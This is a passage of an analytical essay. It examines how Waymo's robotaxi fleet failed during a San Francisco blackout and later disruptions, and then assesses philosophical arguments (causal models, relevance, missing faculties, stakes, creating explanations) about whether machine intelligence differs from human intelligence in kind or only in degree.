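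Waymo had foreseen that traffic lights could go dark, and its software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. The assistant signals the safest action but doesn't steer the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages.

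Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. The first lights went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began clearing its cars from the streets.

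Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be a count of stops, since there weren't that many cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

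The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all the long stops had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so in most of these stops the car was able to cross and was waiting for permission. That matters for judging the software's abilities, but a car waiting for permission could still block an ambulance.

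Somebody had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one employee was on hold for 53 minutes.

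The magazine Fast Company later investigated the blackout using public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that calls to 911 rose by 40%. Six of Waymo's cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf, and seven more blocked a street at Alamo Square. City dispatchers spent a total of almost three hours on the line to Waymo. Futurism's *Beta Tested* quotes a city spokesperson who told Fast Company that they were on hold for most of that time.

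Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told the hearing that the trouble began almost immediately, whereas Waymo says it began in the evening. She also said that emergency crews had to move many of the cars, while Waymo mentions two in its filing. Waymo could help settle this, but its representatives declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January the company withheld even the number of stops. Waymo published that number three weeks later.

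No one has published figures on how human drivers did at the same intersections. They got stuck too, and police had to direct traffic. But a human driver in front of an ambulance can usually see it and pull over without calling anyone.

### How one weakness can stop hundreds of cars

A correlated failure happens when many copies of a system fail together because they share a weakness. Waymo's cars shared their software and a small group of remote assistants. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company had about 70 of these assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

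A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 800 cars are in a blacked-out area, each reaches a dark signal once every 10 minutes of driving, and each of 40 operators takes one minute to answer a request. If all the cars are moving, they reach 80 dark signals a minute. If 10% of these prompt a request, the operators get about 8 requests a minute and start on each one right away, so about 8 cars are stopped at any time.

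Now suppose it gets dark, the traffic becomes chaotic, and 60% of encounters prompt a request. The operators can answer at most 40 a minute, so a line forms. It grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 40 requests a minute:

cars driving × 1/10 × 60% = 40

This gives 667 cars driving and 133 standing still. The table works out other cases in the same way, ignoring random variation.

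| Encounters that prompt a request | Cars standing still | Time each request keeps a car waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8 | 1 minute |
| 30% | 23 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 38 | 1 minute |
| 60% | 133 | 3.3 minutes |
| 80% | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 100% | 400 | 10 minutes |

Going from 10% to 50% adds 30 standing cars, and going from 50% to 60% adds 95. The operators reach their limit at about 53%. The fleet as a whole is brittle, even though each car becomes only gradually more likely to need help.

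If the cars needed help independently of one another, the share of encounters that prompt a request would stay close to 10%, and the operators would almost never get 40 requests in a minute. But a blackout makes all the cars uncertain at once, so the 40 operators who seemed more than enough are too few.

In the real event, robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to a law professor's commentary published by Stanford CIS. The example leaves this out, though it probably made the event worse. A remote assistant might need to free one car before another could move. The commentary points out that this is hard if assistants treat each car as independent.

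Eight hundred human taxi drivers would also hesitate at dark signals, and some would cross recklessly, but they wouldn't all be waiting for the same 40 people. People do fail together in other ways, as when everyone leaves a stadium at once and causes a jam. Because the cars are identical copies, a company can afterwards correct the same mistake in all of them with one update, while each human driver has to learn separately.

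### Whether the fixes carried over

Waymo told the regulator that it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It said it could also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, it described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the company also promised to keep a line of communication open during large events.

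These fixes are sensible. In the invented example, reducing requests from 60% to 50% of encounters would cut the number of standing cars from 133 to 38. But most of the changes to the cars concern dark traffic lights, and the next disruptions had other causes.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in traffic as crowds left a fireworks display on San Francisco's waterfront, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one drove over a lit firework and burned. Heavy traffic after fireworks is predictable, so better planning could have prevented much of this.

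The following month, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan as part of an expansion. A day later, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars kept running into situations they had no script for.

Freeways were a more serious problem. Hatlestad writes that Waymo withdrew from them in May after its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones, and that three cars drove into another closure after a fix. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways everywhere else too. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins describes a car that rolled into a construction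 site without braking, and another that came close to a highway patrol officer after failing to detect his hand signals. He thinks most human drivers would have handled both situations.

Remote help doesn't work well at such speeds. The operator in the invented example takes a minute to answer, and a car going 70 miles per hour covers more than a mile in that time. Stopping to wait is also a poor fallback in a fast lane.

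On 18 November, the day after the state's ban, 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced its fleet. Even so, at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor, and Waymo suspended its service after 11 a.m. One passenger's car stood in a flooded intersection for half an hour before the company's operators managed to move it.

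In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of its robotaxis after some drove into flooded roads, and then tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the opposite problem in November, when cars blocked intersections, apparently because they would not drive through water. More caution alone may replace the first error with the second, and to avoid both, the software must get better at judging how deep the water is.

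The company's own decisions improved more clearly. In the blackout it suspended service almost six hours after the first lights failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that before the next storm the company talked to the city for days and stopped service at 4 a.m., ahead of the worst weather. People at Waymo had learned a general lesson from the blackout, which was to talk to the city early and take the cars off the streets before they fail. The evidence that the cars themselves learned anything so general is much weaker, though no second blackout of that size has tested the specific fix.

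### Who gets the hardest cases

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore get the hardest cases, but only rarely, so they have little chance to practice, and even less as the automation improves.

Flight 447 fits this description closely. The autopilot flew the easy part of the journey and disconnected when the readings stopped making sense, leaving control to pilots who had not trained to fly by hand at that altitude. Waymo's remote assistants practice constantly, but they usually handle only a few requests at a time, and traffic lights being out across a city was new to them as well.

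Simulators can help, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Simulator training covers foreseen emergencies, which are also the ones designers can automate responses to. As they do, people will increasingly be left with emergencies that nobody can train them for directly.

Her argument also affects comparisons between people and machines. If people perform badly after an automatic system disengages, that doesn't show how good they could be with regular practice. An automatic system's success rate looks better than it should if people take over whenever things get difficult. Waymo's crash record, for example, measures the combined performance of the cars and their remote assistants.

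In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), David D. Woods, an engineer who studies how systems cope with surprise, asks what happens when a system reaches the limits of its design. Every system has limited resources and will sooner or later meet demands that exceed them. A system has graceful extensibility if it can find or borrow extra capacity before its own runs out. A system that can't do this is brittle, and it may break down suddenly after seeming to cope.

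As a hospital emergency room fills up, the staff treat people in corridors, call in off-duty colleagues, and send mild cases elsewhere. They start before the last bed is taken because help takes time to arrive. In the blackout, Waymo's extra capacity was its remote assistants, and demand for them rose faster than the company responded. Police officers and firefighters made up some of the shortfall, and when the hotline didn't work, the mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive directly. None of them needed a plan specific to robotaxis to do this.

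Woods's idea separates keeping a system within its limits from extending those limits, a difference the word "fallback" can hide. Suspending a taxi service before a storm only keeps it within its limits, which is a good choice for a taxi company. But fire departments and hospitals have to keep working in the storm. If cities come to depend on robotaxis for evacuations, or on AI systems to dispatch ambulances, suspending service will no longer be safe.

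Engineers can give a fleet some ability to handle unusually high demand. Waymo's new alert warns its staff earlier that they are about to run out of capacity. The company could also let cars cross very quiet intersections without confirmation when the queue of requests gets too long, or have several cars at the same intersection share one answer. These measures don't seem to require a new kind of machine, but each is another prepared response and would have done little for a car standing in a flooded street.

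## Arguments that the gap is one of kind, and the replies

Waymo can keep adding prepared responses for dark traffic lights and flooded streets, and each one will bring its cars a little closer to a good human driver. Some philosophers and scientists think no amount of such progress would give a machine a mind like a person's, because people have something machines lack altogether. They disagree about what it is, and the main candidates are causal understanding, a sense of what is relevant, certain mental faculties, a stake in the outcome, and the ability to create explanations.

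### Causal models

In the Atari video game Frostbite, the player hops across moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares how people and a neural network called the DQN learned the game. The network practiced for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long as a professional gamer, and reached less than 10% of the gamer's score. Two of the researchers watched an expert on video for two minutes and matched the gamer's score after at most 20 minutes of practice.

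Lake and colleagues suggested that people quickly work out what the objects do and what the game is about, and then plan. A person can therefore switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest score or beating a friend by only a little, while the network would have needed retraining.

The general argument is:

1. People understand the world through causal models, which represent what makes things happen.
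2. Neural networks learn associations, meaning which things tend to occur together.
3. Associations are a poor guide once somebody changes how things work. Umbrellas go with rain, but handing out umbrellas won't end a drought.
4. Therefore people can cope with changes and new goals in a way that neural networks cannot.

Lake and colleagues thought future networks might gain causal reasoning, either because engineers built it in or because the networks learned it. Ilievski and colleagues later drew a sharper contrast between "human causal models and AI's deep learning associations".

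The education researcher Stephen Downes (2025) replied that Ilievski and colleagues rely on criticisms of traditional machine learning, and that when they come to generative AI, their argument changes from "it can't" to "we don't know how it does it". One of those criticisms uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learner beats any other on average across every way the world could be. The theorem applies to people too, which is a better objection than Downes's complaint about the criticism's age. People learn well because evolution and experience have suited them to the world as it is, and training can do something similar for a network.

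Downes ran no experiments, but others have since tested newer systems. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models a set of causal problems that 48 students had answered for an earlier study. Each problem describes two independent causes of one effect, as when rain or a sprinkler makes a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained, but rain is less likely if the sprinkler was on, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Psychologists call this inference "explaining away".

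People tend to explain away too little. They also treat one cause as evidence for the other, even when told that the two are independent. Most of the models made neither mistake. They followed the stated causes more strictly than people did, even when random strings of letters replaced the names of the causes so that the models couldn't use what they had learned about the weather or the economy. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) similarly reports that 24 of 30 models explained away more than people.

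Dettki and colleagues described each person's or model's answers with a formula:

probability of the effect = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ is 1 if the first cause is present and 0 if absent, and C₂ does the same for the second cause. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause produces the effect. The background b is the chance that something other than these two causes produces it. The table applies the formula to a wet lawn, using invented strengths and assuming that rain and the sprinkler each occur half the time.

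| Strength of each cause | Background | Chance of rain if the sprinkler was off | Chance of rain if it was on | Explaining away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 54% | 35 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 64% | 55% | 9 points |

Someone who reasons as in the last row explains away very little, but she isn't making a mistake. She is allowing for a cause the problem doesn't mention, such as a neighbor washing his car. Dettki and colleagues found that people allow more for unmentioned causes than most models do, so part of the apparent human bias may be a sensible judgment about how real lawns get wet. But this doesn't justify treating independent causes as linked, a mistake that people made by reasoning more associatively than the models.

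These problems state the causes in words, so they test whether a model can use a causal structure, not whether it can discover one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested discovery in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the positions of planets over time until it predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A system that had worked out Newton's mechanics should have done this easily, but the network's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

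The failure depended on a few design choices. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. They gave a network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also limited the network to the last few positions, it developed internal representations of force. Those positions show too little of the curve for the network to simply continue it, but they are enough for Newton's laws, which need only a planet's current and previous positions if the time between them is short.

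Liu and colleagues knew which law they hoped to find, which must have helped them choose their changes to the network, but none of those changes gave it any information about gravity. The experiment is strong evidence against the view that neural networks can only learn associations. It is also evidence against relying on size, since the original design had not learned Newton's law from 20 billion tokens of training data.

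The claim about associations has the advantage that evidence could refute it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that makes nearly the best decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The better its decisions, the more accurate the model must be. So a system that kept adapting to such changes would refute the claim, even if nobody could find the model inside it.

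The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as labeling a picture, so it doesn't apply to most games. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals over several steps, though not for agents that consider only the next step. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is therefore good evidence that it models their rules. It isn't proof, because no test covers as many changes as the theorems require.

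### Relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers would fail in open situations, where nobody can list in advance the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse race normally looks at the horses' ages, jockeys and past results. But it could also matter that a horse is allergic to goldenrod and that goldenrod is growing by the track. His argument was roughly this:

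1. In an open situation, almost any fact can turn out to be relevant.
2. A computer can pick out the relevant facts only by following rules.
3. Every such rule has exceptions, so the computer needs more rules for when to apply it, and rules for applying those.
4. People avoid this endless series because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out as important.
5. Therefore no computer can handle open situations as people do.

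In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower version of the difficulty, the frame problem, which is how a program can keep track of everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones.

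Language models are good evidence against the second premise. A transformer learns from examples which parts of its input to give the most weight, and has no list of rules about relevance. A defender of Dreyfus could say that a computer still follows rules whenever it multiplies two numbers, but those are rules of arithmetic, not rules about what is relevant. Neurons also obey physical laws, and Dreyfus did not conclude from this that people think by following rules.

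Dreyfus saw this reply coming. In a 1992 edition of his book he accepted that neural networks escape the original argument, but doubted that they would generalize as people do without something like a human brain, body and needs. That turns his argument into a prediction about behavior, and the results so far are mixed. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes in reasoning about actions match three classical difficulties:

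- The frame problem. If you move a chair, the lamp stays where it was.
- The ramification problem, which concerns side effects. If you carry off a tray, the cup on it goes too.
- The qualification problem, which concerns what an action requires. You can't open the door if somebody has locked it.

Dettki and colleagues tested relevance more directly by adding irrelevant text to their causal problems, such as a remark about interest rates in a problem unrelated to banking. Many models then explained away less than before, but asking them to reason step by step largely restored their performance. This puts them in a much better position than Dennett's robots, for which more time to think was the problem.

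*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models have their own frame problem, because they can only handle symbols in ways their training data and design allow, and cannot keep learning as contexts change. If so, the underlying difficulty is learning. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) posed the frame problem to models as a question in ordinary language. This is a sensible start, but it can't reproduce an open situation, because the wording of a question already narrows down what matters.

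A harder test would hide the relevant fact. Suppose an assistant has access to a year of someone's email and has to book a restaurant for her and a friend. One message from March mentions that the friend can't climb stairs. If the argument is right, machines should overlook such facts far more often than a good human assistant, and the gap should widen as the material grows. If machines noticed them about as often as people did, across many sorts of task, the argument would lose most of its support. People also miss relevant facts, even obvious ones. The crew of Air France Flight 447 never recognized that their plane had stalled, even with a warning sounding in the cockpit.

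### Missing faculties

Other researchers accept that machines can reason about causes and relevance but think they lack particular mental abilities. Mineault and colleagues list several, including monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, learning throughout life, and coming up with a new explanation for an observation. People use these abilities in almost every long task, so a system without them will keep failing in ways that people don't.

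Mineault and colleagues trace the gap to the training data, which mostly record what people produced, not how they thought. A finished web page doesn't show the afternoon its designer wasted on a bad layout, or the moment she realized it was bad. The researchers also looked at 37 tests that three AI companies used when releasing new models, and found only two that clearly measure abilities of this kind. They sorted the tests with a language model, so the exact count is open to question. But if developers rarely measure these abilities, nobody knows how far behind the machines are.

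Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it. Another student practices for 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career. Both students are people, so the comparison suggests that machines have too little of some ability rather than lacking it entirely.

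The obvious reply is that engineers can add the missing parts, and Mineault and colleagues themselves propose a way. They would train ordinary models on records of how people think:

- estimates of people's hidden reasoning, which researchers get by fitting psychological models to large amounts of behavior
- recordings of people's eye movements, or of what they say when asked to think aloud
- brain activity recorded while people do the same tasks

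They would keep the basic design and training methods of current AI, and suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone. They admit they don't know whether this would work.

Adding a missing part does concede that the system differed in kind without it. But people who make this argument often want to conclude that no machine can have these abilities, and a list of what today's models lack doesn't support that. Some of these abilities aren't distinctively human either. Rats and monkeys can tell when the rules of a task have changed and adjust their behavior, according to research that Mineault and colleagues cite.

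Adding a part can also produce an imitation of the ability. Richardson and colleagues argue that the memory files of current AI agents only look like learning from experience, because practice doesn't change the system that did it. A violinist doesn't get better by keeping a diary of her mistakes unless the diary changes how she plays. But an agent that rereads its notes may well act differently, so the test is what it can do afterwards. Richardson and colleagues note that some research systems do learn from their own use.

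Refuting the argument would take a system that learns an unfamiliar job over several months, keeps its old skills, and gets better at noticing its own errors. The evidence would be especially strong if this happened after more training of the usual sort. If models trained on vast amounts of data about human thinking still repeated a failing strategy, the case for a missing mechanism would be much stronger.

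### Something at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, separated reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation, which machines do superbly. Judgment is more than that, because somebody who judges is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for it. Smith built on the work of the philosopher John Haugeland, who had written in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". One can set out the argument in four steps:

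1. To judge, you must care whether your picture of a situation matches the situation itself.
2. To care about that, something has to matter to you.
3. Nothing matters to today's machines.
4. Therefore they reckon but do not judge.

A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan knows that a person may die if she is wrong, so she looks again. MYCIN had no way to represent death. A modern language model can write movingly about death, but Smith would say that nothing is at stake for the model when it reads the scan.

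The best reply is that this may be a claim about the meaning of "judgment", not about how well a system performs. If a machine finds more tumors than the doctor and raises fewer false alarms, patients have good reason to prefer it, whatever they call its work. Having a lot at stake can also make people judge worse. Courts don't let a judge decide a case in which she has money invested. Smith could fairly answer that he never meant self-interest, and that an impartial judge still cares about reaching the right verdict.

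Smith's argument does matter for performance if caring makes people do things that reckoning doesn't, such as checking an answer that nobody will grade. Richardson and colleagues list being answerable to others as a feature of intelligent work, and they review attempts to reproduce it by having several copies of a model debate. With the same amount of computation, a debate is not reliably better than letting one model answer several times and taking the most common answer. The copies challenge each other, but on average this doesn't bring them closer to the truth. That fits Smith's view, but a more ordinary explanation is that copies of the same model share the same blind spots.

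People who think judgment requires stakes therefore need to say which of two claims they mean. If they mean that systems with nothing at stake will make worse decisions, a long record of good machine decisions in unfamiliar cases would count against them. If they mean that such decisions wouldn't be judgments however good they were, no record could count against them, and the argument can't help a hospital decide whether to buy a machine, though it could still help decide who should answer for the machine's mistakes.

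### All or nothing

The physicist David Deutsch holds that the important ability is creating explanations, and that it doesn't come in degrees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he compares it to other sudden jumps in reach, such as one in the history of number systems that left little room for a halfway stage. People using tally marks or Roman numerals had to keep adding symbols to write larger numbers, until a system of ten digits whose value depends on their position let them write any whole number.

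Deutsch thinks people made a similar jump. They can explain things that no one has experienced, such as the inside of a star, and he sees no subject that is closed to them. On his view, a mind either has the ability to explain anything that has an explanation or lacks it entirely, so a program that keeps improving at tests isn't getting closer to having it. But he believes that the laws of physics allow a computer to have this ability, and that somebody first has to discover how to program it.

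The weak step in the argument is inferring how an ability arises from how far it reaches. Even if unlimited reach is all or nothing, some minds could still create real explanations in some fields and not in others. Nobody has shown that human reach is unlimited, either, since people who can't find an explanation don't know whether they need more time or a different kind of brain.

It is hard to say what a partial ability to explain things would look like. A system that explained only 30% of the puzzles researchers gave it could have the full ability but too little time, just as a slow computer that can run any program will finish most of them late. Better evidence of a partial ability would be a system that produced new and correct explanations in one subject but made no progress in another, however much time and information it had.

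The planet networks suggest how to look for one. Researchers could train a system only on records made before some discovery. If it proposed an explanation and then used it to answer a different kind of question, such as going from orbits to tides, it would have done more than fit a curve. Liu and colleagues' network represented force, but it falls short of this because people chose the data, how much of the past it could see and the law to look for, and it did not have to notice that orbits needed explaining. A Deutschian would say that the researchers created the explanation. That looks right, but it would be harder to defend if systems took over those choices one at a time.

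### The positive case for degree

The first argument for a difference in degree is that supposed gaps in kind have often narrowed. The DQN's poor score at Frostbite is a small example. Lake and colleagues reported that newer versions of the same network soon reached 83% and then 96% of the professional gamer's score. The designers had changed how the network reused its past experience and shared parameters, but had not given it a causal theory of ice floes.

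In Mineault and colleagues' figures, task length rose 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos, and scores on the ARC games rose from below 1% to near the maximum within months. If machines had lacked some essential ingredient for these tasks, one would expect progress to stall until somebody added it. Progress did sometimes stall, as on the first ARC puzzles before reasoning models, but the ingredient then added was a new way of using the same kind of network.

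Some systems fall between single-task programs and more general ones. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) describes how AlphaZero learned chess in 9 hours, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) in 12 hours, and Go in 13 days. It used the same method for all three games but had to be trained separately for each. Deep Blue could play one game, AlphaZero's method could master three, and a language model can attempt most things that people do with text. The article nevertheless suggests that human intelligence is not computable, because no machine had reached the top levels of its ranking. That doesn't follow, because the limits of the machines that existed in 2019 aren't necessarily the limits of every possible machine.

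These intermediate systems show only that the number of tasks a machine can take on comes in degrees, which hardly anyone denies. They don't show that one underlying quantity produced the change, because engineers replaced the main mechanism, rather than enlarging it, between Deep Blue and AlphaZero and again between AlphaZero and language models.

A more serious weakness in the case is that a rising score doesn't show that the machine works as people do or will behave as they do outside the test. The improved Frostbite networks almost matched the gamer's score, but only after a vast amount of practice. After two hours, about as long as the gamer had practiced, one of them was hardly better than pressing buttons at random, and after 231 hours it had reached only 46% of the gamer's score.

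Richardson and colleagues cite the example of Centaur, a language model that researchers trained on more than ten million choices people had made in 160 experiments. It predicted people's choices in new tasks better than models that psychologists had designed for those tasks. But when other researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made with the original instructions. People would have chosen differently, since they would no longer have known what the task was. Centaur had learned to predict people's choices without using the meaning of the instructions.

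This weakness doesn't prove a difference in kind. Two systems can work differently because one has much less of something, and better tests might show the gap closing there too. But it does mean that anyone who argues from test scores has to keep changing the test.

### What each argument could establish

Even a sound argument might establish less than its supporters want. For each argument, the table shows what kind of difference it would support in Adler's terms, and whether it concerns what a system achieves, how the system works or how it learns.

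| Argument | Mainly concerns | Difference it would establish if sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People have causal models and machines have associations | Process and learning | Superficial if enough varied training produces causal models, radical if it never could |
| No rules can settle what is relevant | Process | Radical for rule-based programs, probably only apparent for language models |
| Machines lack particular faculties | Learning, and process for self-monitoring | Radical for a system that cannot change through use, but possible to repair |
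| Judgment needs something at stake | Process | Radical, though perhaps only in what counts as judgment |
| Creating explanations is all or nothing | Achievement, explained by process | Radical if it depends on the right program, superficial if a threshold in some graded ability produces it |

If a model's weights are fixed after training, making it ten times larger will not enable it to learn from its work, so in this respect it differs radically from an apprentice. An engineer could remove this difference by letting the weights change, if she could also keep the model from losing what it had already learned.

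The planet networks are harder to classify. Both versions can use earlier positions, and researchers can raise or lower the number of positions available. Changing that number replaced curve fitting with representations of force, which makes the difference superficial in Adler's sense. But the number had to be lowered, so making everything bigger would have moved the network away from representing Newtonian forces.
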